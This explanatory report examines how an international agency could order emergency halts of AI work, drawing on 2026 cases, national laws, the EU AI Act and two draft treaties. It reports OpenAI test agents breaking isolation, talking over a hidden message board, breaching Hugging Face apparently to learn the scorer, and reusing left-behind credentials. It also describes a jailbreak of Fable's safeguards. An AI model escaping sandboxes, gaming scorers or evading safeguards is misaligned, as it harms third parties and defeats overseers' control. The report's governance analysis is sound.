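# Emergency decision procedures for an international agency to halt or restrict dangerous AI work

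## What an emergency halt by an international agency would involve

An emergency halt is an order from an international agency to stop AI work at once, before the agency completes its normal procedure. It is one kind of emergency order, which is a temporary decision to halt or restrict an activity, made faster than usual. The halt might apply to a training run, which is the computation that creates or modifies an AI model, or to the operation of a model that millions of people already use. International bodies hold urgent powers over disease outbreaks, weapons inspections and seabed mining, but no worldwide body holds such a power over AI. The evidence on how one might work therefore comes from draft treaties, AI shutdowns that happened without an agency, and the experience of those existing bodies.

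### Nobody holds the power yet

As far as public reports show, at the start of December 2026 no worldwide body could order an AI company to stop anything. In a July opinion piece, *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) wrote that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work or an arrangement for evaluating training runs. The European Commission is a partial exception. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to restrict a general-purpose AI model's access to the EU market, but it cannot stop a training run in Texas or Shanghai.

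The UN's own AI bodies do a different job. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a "Global Dialogue" on AI in August 2025, and *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their tasks as assessing evidence and building agreement. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries, including China and Russia, founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its aims are cooperation and global governance, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and these do not amount to a power to shut down a laboratory.

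One declaration points towards an emergency role. In the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), twenty-two political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states is the first step in an emergency procedure, but the declaration does not specify what they could then decide. According to InfoCom's Greek report *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause in AI development, and neither the United States nor China signed. Leaders from 31 countries joined a follow-up meeting in October, after which experts were to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*.

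On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP dispatch, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Two days later, a UN committee approved a draft that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Governments this divided over who hosts discussions seem unlikely to give an international agency the power to stop a company's flagship model.

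The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty. MIRI's *Summary*, a guide to the draft, concedes that states lack the will for such a treaty today, but argues that a crisis or a near miss could change this quickly. That is a guess about politics, but it is also a reason to work out the procedure early, since governments that improvise one during a crisis will have little time to consider how it could be abused.

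### The parts of an agency

Most international agencies have a similar structure. An assembly of all member states meets rarely, often once a year. Between its meetings, an executive council of a smaller group of member states makes decisions for the agency. A secretariat of permanent staff does the daily work, led by a director-general whom the member states appoint. The World Health Organization (WHO), the International Atomic Energy Agency and the chemical weapons agency in The Hague all follow this pattern, though some of the names differ.

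Councils exist largely because assemblies are slow. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, told a Geneva summit in July 2026 that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The council in MIRI's draft would at first have only two members, the United States and China, who would decide by unanimity. They would appoint the director-general of a technical body, who could change key thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days without their approval.

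In an emergency, the secretariat is on duty at night and sees the monitoring data first, but its staff are not accountable to voters and have no police under their command. Council members represent the governments that would have to carry out the order, but they need instructions from those governments before they can vote.

### What an order could stop, and who would have to stop it

A training run is the most obvious target. Its size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations it performs. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. Runs on that scale need large sites full of specialised chips, so an agency might be able to find them. A pause need not destroy the work, because developers save copies of a model as it trains and can resume from the last one.

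Halting a deployed model is more disruptive, because customers lose a service they may depend on. It also works only while the developer controls the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Once the weights leave a provider's control, nobody can recall them, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. An agency could also order the shutdown of a whole chip cluster. This would stop everything else running on the cluster too, but inspectors would not have to work out which program is the dangerous one. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, hardware that cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025.

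A class of research is the hardest thing to halt. The same draft would restrict, among other things, research on training methods that sharply cut the computing power an advanced system needs. A few people can do such work with a whiteboard and a modest computer. An agency can ban it quickly but may not know for years whether anyone has complied, which is why the draft adds protected channels for whistleblowers.

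In each of these cases, the agency would normally give its order to the state where the work takes place, not to the company, and the state would have to enforce it under its own law. MIRI's draft follows this model. Each member promises neither to conduct forbidden training nor to permit it within its jurisdiction, and must create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions. For the larger permitted runs, the technical body could pause a run that alarmed it more directly, because inspectors would already be at the site, but only where the state had let them in beforehand.

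An agency could order a halt within the hour and still have no effect if the state has no legal power to pass the order on. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. Perez also notes that Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping AI. Some proposals would fill this gap in national law. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, published an outline on 30 November for legislation that would let government block models deemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. For an international order to work, every country with a large AI company would need a similar law.

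### Seven questions for any emergency procedure

Existing agencies answer the following questions very differently, and most of the ways an emergency power can fail involve one of these questions.

1. Who can start it? The trigger is the event, finding or request that sets an emergency procedure going. Sometimes one official holds it: the WHO Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC, which is an alarm and not an order to stop anything. Sometimes another government holds it, as with a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at the request of another member state. An automatic trigger needs nobody. It is a condition fixed in advance, such as a run passing a certain number of FLOP, that brings a restriction into force without a new decision.

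2. On what evidence? The bar may be a suspicion, a measurement or the finding of an expert committee. With AI, most of the relevant evidence sits on the company's own computers, so this question is partly about access.

3. By what vote? Many bodies require a supermajority, a share above one half such as two thirds or three quarters. What the votes are for matters as much as how many there must be. Under a green-light rule an action goes ahead only if enough council members vote for it; under a red-light rule it goes ahead unless enough of them vote to stop it. In a council of 15 with a two-thirds requirement, ten votes are necessary either way. Six members who stay at home therefore kill a halt under the green-light rule and save it under the red-light rule. A third method, the silence procedure, does without a vote: a text is adopted if no member objects before a deadline.

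4. Within what time? A deadline for the decision is of little use if the state has no deadline for enforcing it.

5. What is the default outcome? This is what happens if the deciding body does nothing or cannot agree. Usually the answer is that work continues. A reverse vote turns this round, so that failure to agree brings a restriction into force or keeps it there.

6. For how long? A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless the body renews it. A confirmation vote is a later vote without which the emergency order lapses, and it lets an agency act first and argue afterwards.

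7. Who reviews it? Somebody has to be able to lift the order, hear the company's or the state's objections and decide when work may resume. Perez found no complete account of the conditions for resuming in any of the forty instruments.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An agency can err by ordering a halt that isn't needed, or by ordering a necessary halt too late or never. Perez illustrates both errors with the red emergency stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button for no reason can throw people off their feet.

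A needless halt to AI work delays the developer and deprives its customers of a service. It may also help a competitor, which gives that competitor's government a motive to raise false alarms. Even a sensible halt can be disruptive. When the US aviation authority stopped flights nationwide in autumn 2026, it disrupted the journeys of as many as 1.5 million passengers, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a UN Foundation newsletter. More than 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely over four hours because controllers had standing procedures to follow. AI has few such rehearsed procedures, so an equally cautious halt would probably cause more disruption.

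If the agency orders a halt too late, the order may be impossible to carry out because people have already lost control of the AI system. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the UN's scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

In the first hours of an emergency, an agency has a worrying signal and cannot tell whether the danger is real, so guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. If the agency lowers the bar for acting, it will stop more real dangers but also more harmless projects. If it raises the bar or waits for more evidence, it will spare the harmless projects but give the real dangers more time. Changing the voting rule mostly trades one error for the other, while better monitoring and faster inspections can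 reduce both. Pauses that do little damage and can be reversed also help, because they limit the harm from a false alarm.

Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, coded by two language models, and found that the system was not stopped in roughly eighty percent of them. This supports the worry that necessary halts won't happen, but it provides little evidence about needless halts, because a collection of harms will mostly leave out cases in which somebody stopped a system that would have done no harm.

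### One order, two procedures

In a hypothetical case, an agency's monitoring staff see a training run exchange data with outside computers that it should be unable to reach. It is 22:00 on a Friday, and the company blames a faulty log. A proposed order would stop the run for 72 hours.

Suppose first that the director-general can decide alone. She calls the company, listens to her technical staff and signs the order at 23:30, and the state's enforcement agency stops the run by 02:00. Anything that was escaping has had four hours to do so. If the log was faulty, the company has lost a weekend of computing time on a very expensive cluster because one person believed the wrong account. The procedure is also quick only if the director-general is willing to act. She may prefer to wait until Monday if she hopes for a second term and her agency depends on money from the state in question.

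Under a green-light rule, the same order might instead need approval from two thirds of a 15-member council. In this scenario, delegates send the file to their capitals, two governments ask for the company's reply in writing, and the council votes at 18:00 on Sunday. Nine members vote in favour, four vote against and two are absent, so the order fails by one vote, 44 hours after the first signal. The council has prevented a mistake if the log was faulty, and the engineers have probably found the fault by now. But if the log was accurate, the run has continued throughout. The fifteen governments may not have judged better than one official, because they were all reading the same short memo from the secretariat.

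Under different rules, the nine-to-four split could have been enough to sustain a halt. If the director-general's order had taken effect on Friday night under a red-light rule, its opponents would have needed ten votes to lift it, and they had four. If the order had needed confirmation by a simple majority, nine votes would have been enough. If it had needed confirmation by two-thirds, it would have lapsed, and the company could have restarted the run on Sunday evening while nobody was yet sure what the log had recorded.

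## Two AI shutdowns in 2026 and the legal powers behind them

AI companies had to halt leading systems quickly twice in the summer of 2026, with no international agency involved. In June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter, and the company began switching off two models for every customer the same day. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models (programs that pursue long tasks with little supervision) broke into another company's servers. OpenAI began to stop its agents eight days later, after an alarm about something else. These cases are evidence of how fast a halt can happen and how little law supports one.

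### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and the company gave it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable, filters called classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Three days later, on a Friday, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Perez cites an Axios report, according to whose headline the company had 90 minutes to comply. The deadline would have been 6:51 p.m. if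 the 90 minutes began when the letter arrived.

Although the directive did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. Its other models stayed online. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, a similar order might cut off far fewer people.

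The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. By that evening, the company had received only verbal evidence of it. The company said the method consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, in an exercise that took thousands of hours, and no tester had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. The company argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new model releases.

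It complied anyway. It also accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as the government uses a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this dispute and wrote its account within hours, and the government disclosed no specific finding, so outsiders can't tell whether the halt was needed. Before Fable came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. This is only weak evidence that there was something to fix, because a company losing customers every day would probably have patched a trivial hole too.

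Access returned in stages. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, Anthropic restored access on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter. Perez describes an orderly sequence in which the company withdrew the models, fixed the defect, had the government validate the fix and then restored access. No statute required these steps. The directive has not been published, so outsiders cannot check whether it had an end date or a route of appeal.

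Its legal basis is equally unclear. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14,409, on AI innovation and security, only a week earlier, but that order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Export-control law governs what foreigners may obtain, and it led to a shutdown here only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from everyone else. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6. The request rested on voluntary agreements, and OpenAI complied under protest. In both cases the government got what it wanted by using measures that weren't designed to halt an AI model.

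The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that a halt can be just as urgent but less opaque. The US aviation authority grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, within days of its second crash and before anyone had established the cause. It acted under a statute, published its order and let planes already in the air finish their flights. It lifted the grounding in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. However, the regulators had two wrecks as evidence, which is more than anyone is likely to have in the first hours of an AI emergency.

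If a shutdown order is based on a statute, the company can also challenge it in court, although winning may not restart the work. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt because the injunction covered only the first order. An AI agency that halts a whole class of training runs because of one bad run should expect the same objection.

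### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. METR, an AI evaluation group, investigated what happened with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

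Most dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The entry for 7 August comes from Perez. All clock times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team observes an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
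| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal server; OpenAI discovers that agents have administrator access to it, takes it offline and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | The cyber tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First confirmed extraction of internal data from Hugging Face |
| 11–13 July | Agents spread through parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
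| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion without knowing its source |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and blocks the test completely |
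| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23 July | All work involving the main model's family is reported shut down, with the weights locked away |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of that model and stops models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model, which it had missed |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some internal work on Astra, a newer model |

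Hugging Face made the first successful stop. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, reports that the company detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. These accounts do not establish which day the company first detected the attack. Part of the attack may have ended by itself. METR found that many of the agents' runs cut off early on 12 July but could not establish why.

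Any company may shut intruders out of its own machines, so Hugging Face needed nobody's permission, but it could protect only itself. It reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but the attacker was still anonymous and the tests at OpenAI kept running. On 19 July another group of agents, running on a different internal model, used credentials that the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to an OpenAI server.

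OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which OpenAI described how it happened. OpenAI had found Hugging Face passwords among its agents' files and asked for help cancelling them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI, which had the power to stop the agents, had earlier contacted Hugging Face as a customer, seeking reassurance. Willison dates that enquiry to 16 July, while the technical report gives 17 July.

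### Who could have stopped the agents sooner

OpenAI owned the computers, so it could have halted the tests on any day in the table. No government ordered it to, and neither company's account suggests that any government could have.

The first recorded decision not to halt came on 27 June, 22 days before the runs stopped. The on-call staff saw what looked like hacking inside a test designed to provoke hacking, and interrupting the test would have meant losing results. But they had also linked the activity to a message board that should not have existed, and a different team had seen something similar a month earlier. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise on 5 and 6 July that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

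On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to go from the alert to the first stop. An agent completed its assigned challenge three minutes before responders began to intervene. Shutting down everything related to the main model took ten more days because copies and derived versions were running in different places. A 24-hour deadline in an emergency order would have passed long before OpenAI found the last of them, even though it had full access to its own systems.

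OpenAI plans to set fixed severity levels at which staff must escalate a problem, and to clarify who may pause or end an activity and who may approve restarting it. This implies that the rules were unclear in June.

Outside researchers have checked only part of these events. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives a wider window, starting on 26 June, but almost every transcript it reviewed dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own handling of the incident was out of scope, so the account of the decision on 27 June rests on OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says that, except where the report notes it, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access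 to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

The pauses that followed were voluntary too. In its notice of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a review with outside advisers and oversight from its own safety committee. The 25 July halt to the main model's training also covered derived models, but OpenAI alone decides which of the affected models may run again and under what restrictions.

OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra in August. Its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, commits it to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused the internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued,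 as Perez points out. Under this kind of policy, the developer runs the tests, judges the results and decides how much work to stop.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez found that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of past incidents, which suggests that the Hugging Face case is typical, although the figures need careful interpretation.

The data come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near misses. Perez used the May 2026 version, which predates both of the summer's cases and contains 1,480 incidents since 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the remaining 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez resolved differences between their codings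 under rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

The study counts 972 of these as having no stop. Withdrawing a product after the harm is complete does not qualify as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study codes the incident as having no stop.

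In the other 241 incidents, something did interrupt the system:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The developer or another private organisation | 76 |
| A government agency | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

So the literal kill switch was the rarest kind of stop, and people in institutions made most of the others.

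In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but Perez attributes its absence to missing legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and to missing technology in 126. This supports the case for new legal powers, but mostly for harms such as deepfakes and biased software. But among systems that act as agents, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only 5. Those 30 cases are a poor guide to runaway AI agents, since 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots.

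The 80 percent figure is fairly robust as a description of this catalogue. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents, and settling the disputed cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86 percent. They agreed on whether a stop was possible in only 60 percent of incidents. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the models agreed and changed the coding in five.

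The split between legal and technical gaps is even weaker. It has no agreement figure, and it depends on a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of reliable technical filters would count many of these cases as technical gaps instead.

### Laws that let a government order a halt

The seven laws with binding stopping requirements, out of the forty instruments in Perez's survey, differ greatly in what they allow.

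| Law | Who can act | What can stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | A system, through an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister | Conduct that breaches the Act's safety duties | After a finding of breach |
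| Vietnam, Law on AI | The competent state agency | A system, through suspension or recall | A serious incident |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | Regulators | A service | The provider refuses to correct a problem, or the case is serious |
| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | Providers and regulators | A service | The provider finds a major security threat, or refuses to make corrections |
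| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider, with enforcement through the courts | A customer's licence to use a system | The customer removes the system's ability to label its output |
| European Union, AI Act | The European Commission, for general-purpose models | A model's availability on the EU market | Where "necessary and appropriate" |

South Korea's older law comes closest to providing an emergency halt power, and its trigger does not depend on the company's own assessment. But it gives the power to every central agency, without a dedicated office to use it, and Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency. Vietnam has the clearest division of responsibilities, but no frontier developer is based there.

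Training runs are a conspicuous gap in these legal powers. California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a training run, the finished model and every derivative under their control. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Perez finds no requirement in force that goes as far.

The count of seven out of forty makes the available legal powers look weaker than they are. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots that all address the same problem, so without them the count would be seven out of 27. The survey also leaves out general laws that a government can use against an AI company, and the Fable directive showed how forceful those can be. The count is a fair measure of how little AI law deals with stopping, but a much poorer one of what a determined government can do, at least where the company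 is within its reach.

### The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission has the most developed of these procedures. Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, as Fable and GPT-5.6 can. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. It works through its AI Office, and Articles 90 to 93 of the Act set out what the office may do.

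Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. An alert does not itself halt anything, but it allows the Commission to use its other powers to assess the matter, after informing a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can also act without an alert.

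Under Article 91 the Commission can require documents and other information from the provider. The panel can ask it to do this if the experts need the material for their work. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the same board. It may do this when the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

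The power to halt a model is in Article 93, which lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

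The Commission may demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but the clause on restriction and recall contains no such condition. Taken literally, the wording lets the Commission demand these more drastic measures without an evaluation. The Commission would probably hesitate to do so, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and the company could challenge a recall in court.

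None of the four articles sets a deadline for the whole process. The Commission sets a response deadline in each request for information or access. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety checks. Under those rules, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but in an urgent case the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. The ordinary route, with documents, an evaluation and a dialogue, seems likely to take months. The urgent route could in principle take days or even hours, but nobody has shown that it can.

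The Commission does not appear to have ordered any restriction so far. Perez discusses the power in a text dated 4 October, two months after it became enforceable, and mentions no use of it. This is weak evidence, since the Commission could persuade a company to change a model through private dialogue without leaving a public record.

The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model would have suited the Fable case far better than the Hugging Face attack. Fable was a commercial product, and restrictions are meant for models of that kind on the EU market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It was never on the market, so it could not have been recalled. OpenAI's tests would have continued however quickly the Commission acted. Stopping them would have required a power over what a developer runs on its own computers.

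### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress would create something closer to that power. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the intrusion, with Representative Moran as its only cosponsor. Developers above set levels of computing power and revenue would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down completely.

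After a defined type of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to take proportionate action, from slowing a system to turning it off. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have to decide within five days, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The developer could also take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days. If the Secretary ordered a stop, the model's weights and activity records would have to be kept, which would help investigators judge later whether the stop had been justified.

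The procedure is fast and has a proper route of appeal, while the Fable directive appears to have had neither advantage. But it starts only once an incident has happened, so it could not prevent the first one. It sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming, so a halt could continue indefinitely unless the Secretary or a court ended it. It also binds only the company that operates the AI system. If that company had lost control of the system, the Secretary could not use the bill to order a data centre or cloud provider to cut off the machines.

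Congress had not passed the bill by 4 October 2026, when Perez completed his survey. It had gone to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

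## Two draft AI treaties that give a director-general thirty-day emergency powers

Every power described so far belongs to a single government or to the European Union. Two draft treaties from late 2025 would give an international agency the power to halt AI training in any member state. Both would also let the agency's director-general, acting alone, change the central rules for thirty days in an emergency.

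The earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. The book calls for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI's draft followed in November. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2026 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both drafts have fifteen articles and share most of their wording, but they differ mainly in who votes.

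Both treaties are sketches. The book's drafters write that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well, and both texts describe their numbers as guesses.

### What the drafts forbid before any emergency

Both drafts set the same limits. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of a finished model above 10²³. A state must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the agency before they start. Smaller runs need no permission. The drafters estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the reporting threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

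These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was already on the market in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. Under either treaty, training of leading models would already have stopped long before any emergency. The emergency powers therefore deal with mid-sized runs, new training methods and cheating.

| Article | Book's draft | MIRI's draft |
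|---|---|---|
| III: council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, at first |
| III: emergency change, days 1–30 | Director-general alone | Director-general alone, perhaps subject to a veto |
| III: after day 30 | Majority of members present and voting | Both countries |
| IV: start of a reported run | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
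| IV: pause order | The agency, with no time limit | The technical body, with no time limit |
| X: challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Both countries |
| XI: finding of a violation | Majority | Both countries |
| XII: use of force | Any member state, with review afterwards | Any member state, with review afterwards |
| XIV: amendments | Any member state can block one | Both countries decide for everyone |

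### What the director-general can change alone

Article III's emergency power is almost identical in the two drafts. When a change is time-sensitive and inaction would pose a security risk, the director-general may put it into force immediately. The power covers changes to the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computing power. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could now produce a model that would previously have taken 10²⁵, so the old cap would no longer prevent the training of such models. The director-general could cut the cap to 10²³ the same afternoon and add the method to the banned research. The drafters worry about such cases, citing an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability threefold each year,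 and that the transformer (the design behind today's language models) alone cut it about sevenfold.

The power is less suited to stopping a single suspicious run, because it changes a rule for every member. To stop a run that has used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the director-general would have to set the cap below that figure worldwide. Any state that found a run above the new cap would then have to halt and report it, and work could resume only with the agency's approval.

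Neither text limits the size or direction of a change, so a director-general could loosen a threshold if she could present the old one as a security risk. The texts also don't forbid her to issue the same change again on day 31. If she expected to lose the confirmation vote, she might keep the change in force by renewing it herself.

An emergency change could also have military consequences. Under Article II, unauthorised development that breaks the limits in Article IV counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Article XII allows any member state to use necessary and proportionate force against such an attempt. If a company kept training for a day after the director-general lowered the cap, its data centre could become a lawful target under the treaty. The drafters may not have intended one official's decision to have this effect, but it follows from Articles II and XII.

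The power over research is probably the weakest of the three in practice. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. From the outset, the book's draft restricts almost any improvement in the methods behind leading models, while MIRI's draft restricts only work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. MIRI's draft therefore leaves more research for a director-general to restrict in an emergency.

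### How few votes could confirm a change

Under Article III of the book's draft, the council first tries to reach consensus. If it has not done so after 24 hours, it votes, and it must accept the change if a majority of "members present and voting" are in favour. A quorum is two thirds of the council.

Two thirds of the 15-member council is ten members. If ten attend and all of them vote, six votes, or 40 percent of the council, are enough to confirm the change. All six could come from elected members, so a rule that binds the United States and China could be confirmed without either country voting for it.

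Even fewer votes could be enough. Under the UN General Assembly's rules, members that abstain do not count as voting. If the council followed that practice and five of the ten members abstained, three votes would confirm the change. If nine abstained, one vote would be enough. The draft contains no definition, so it is safer to assume that six votes are needed, but negotiators should revise the phrase.

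Confirming a worldwide restriction may also take fewer votes than sending inspectors to one building. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council" for a challenge inspection, which most naturally means eight of the 15 members, regardless of how many attend.

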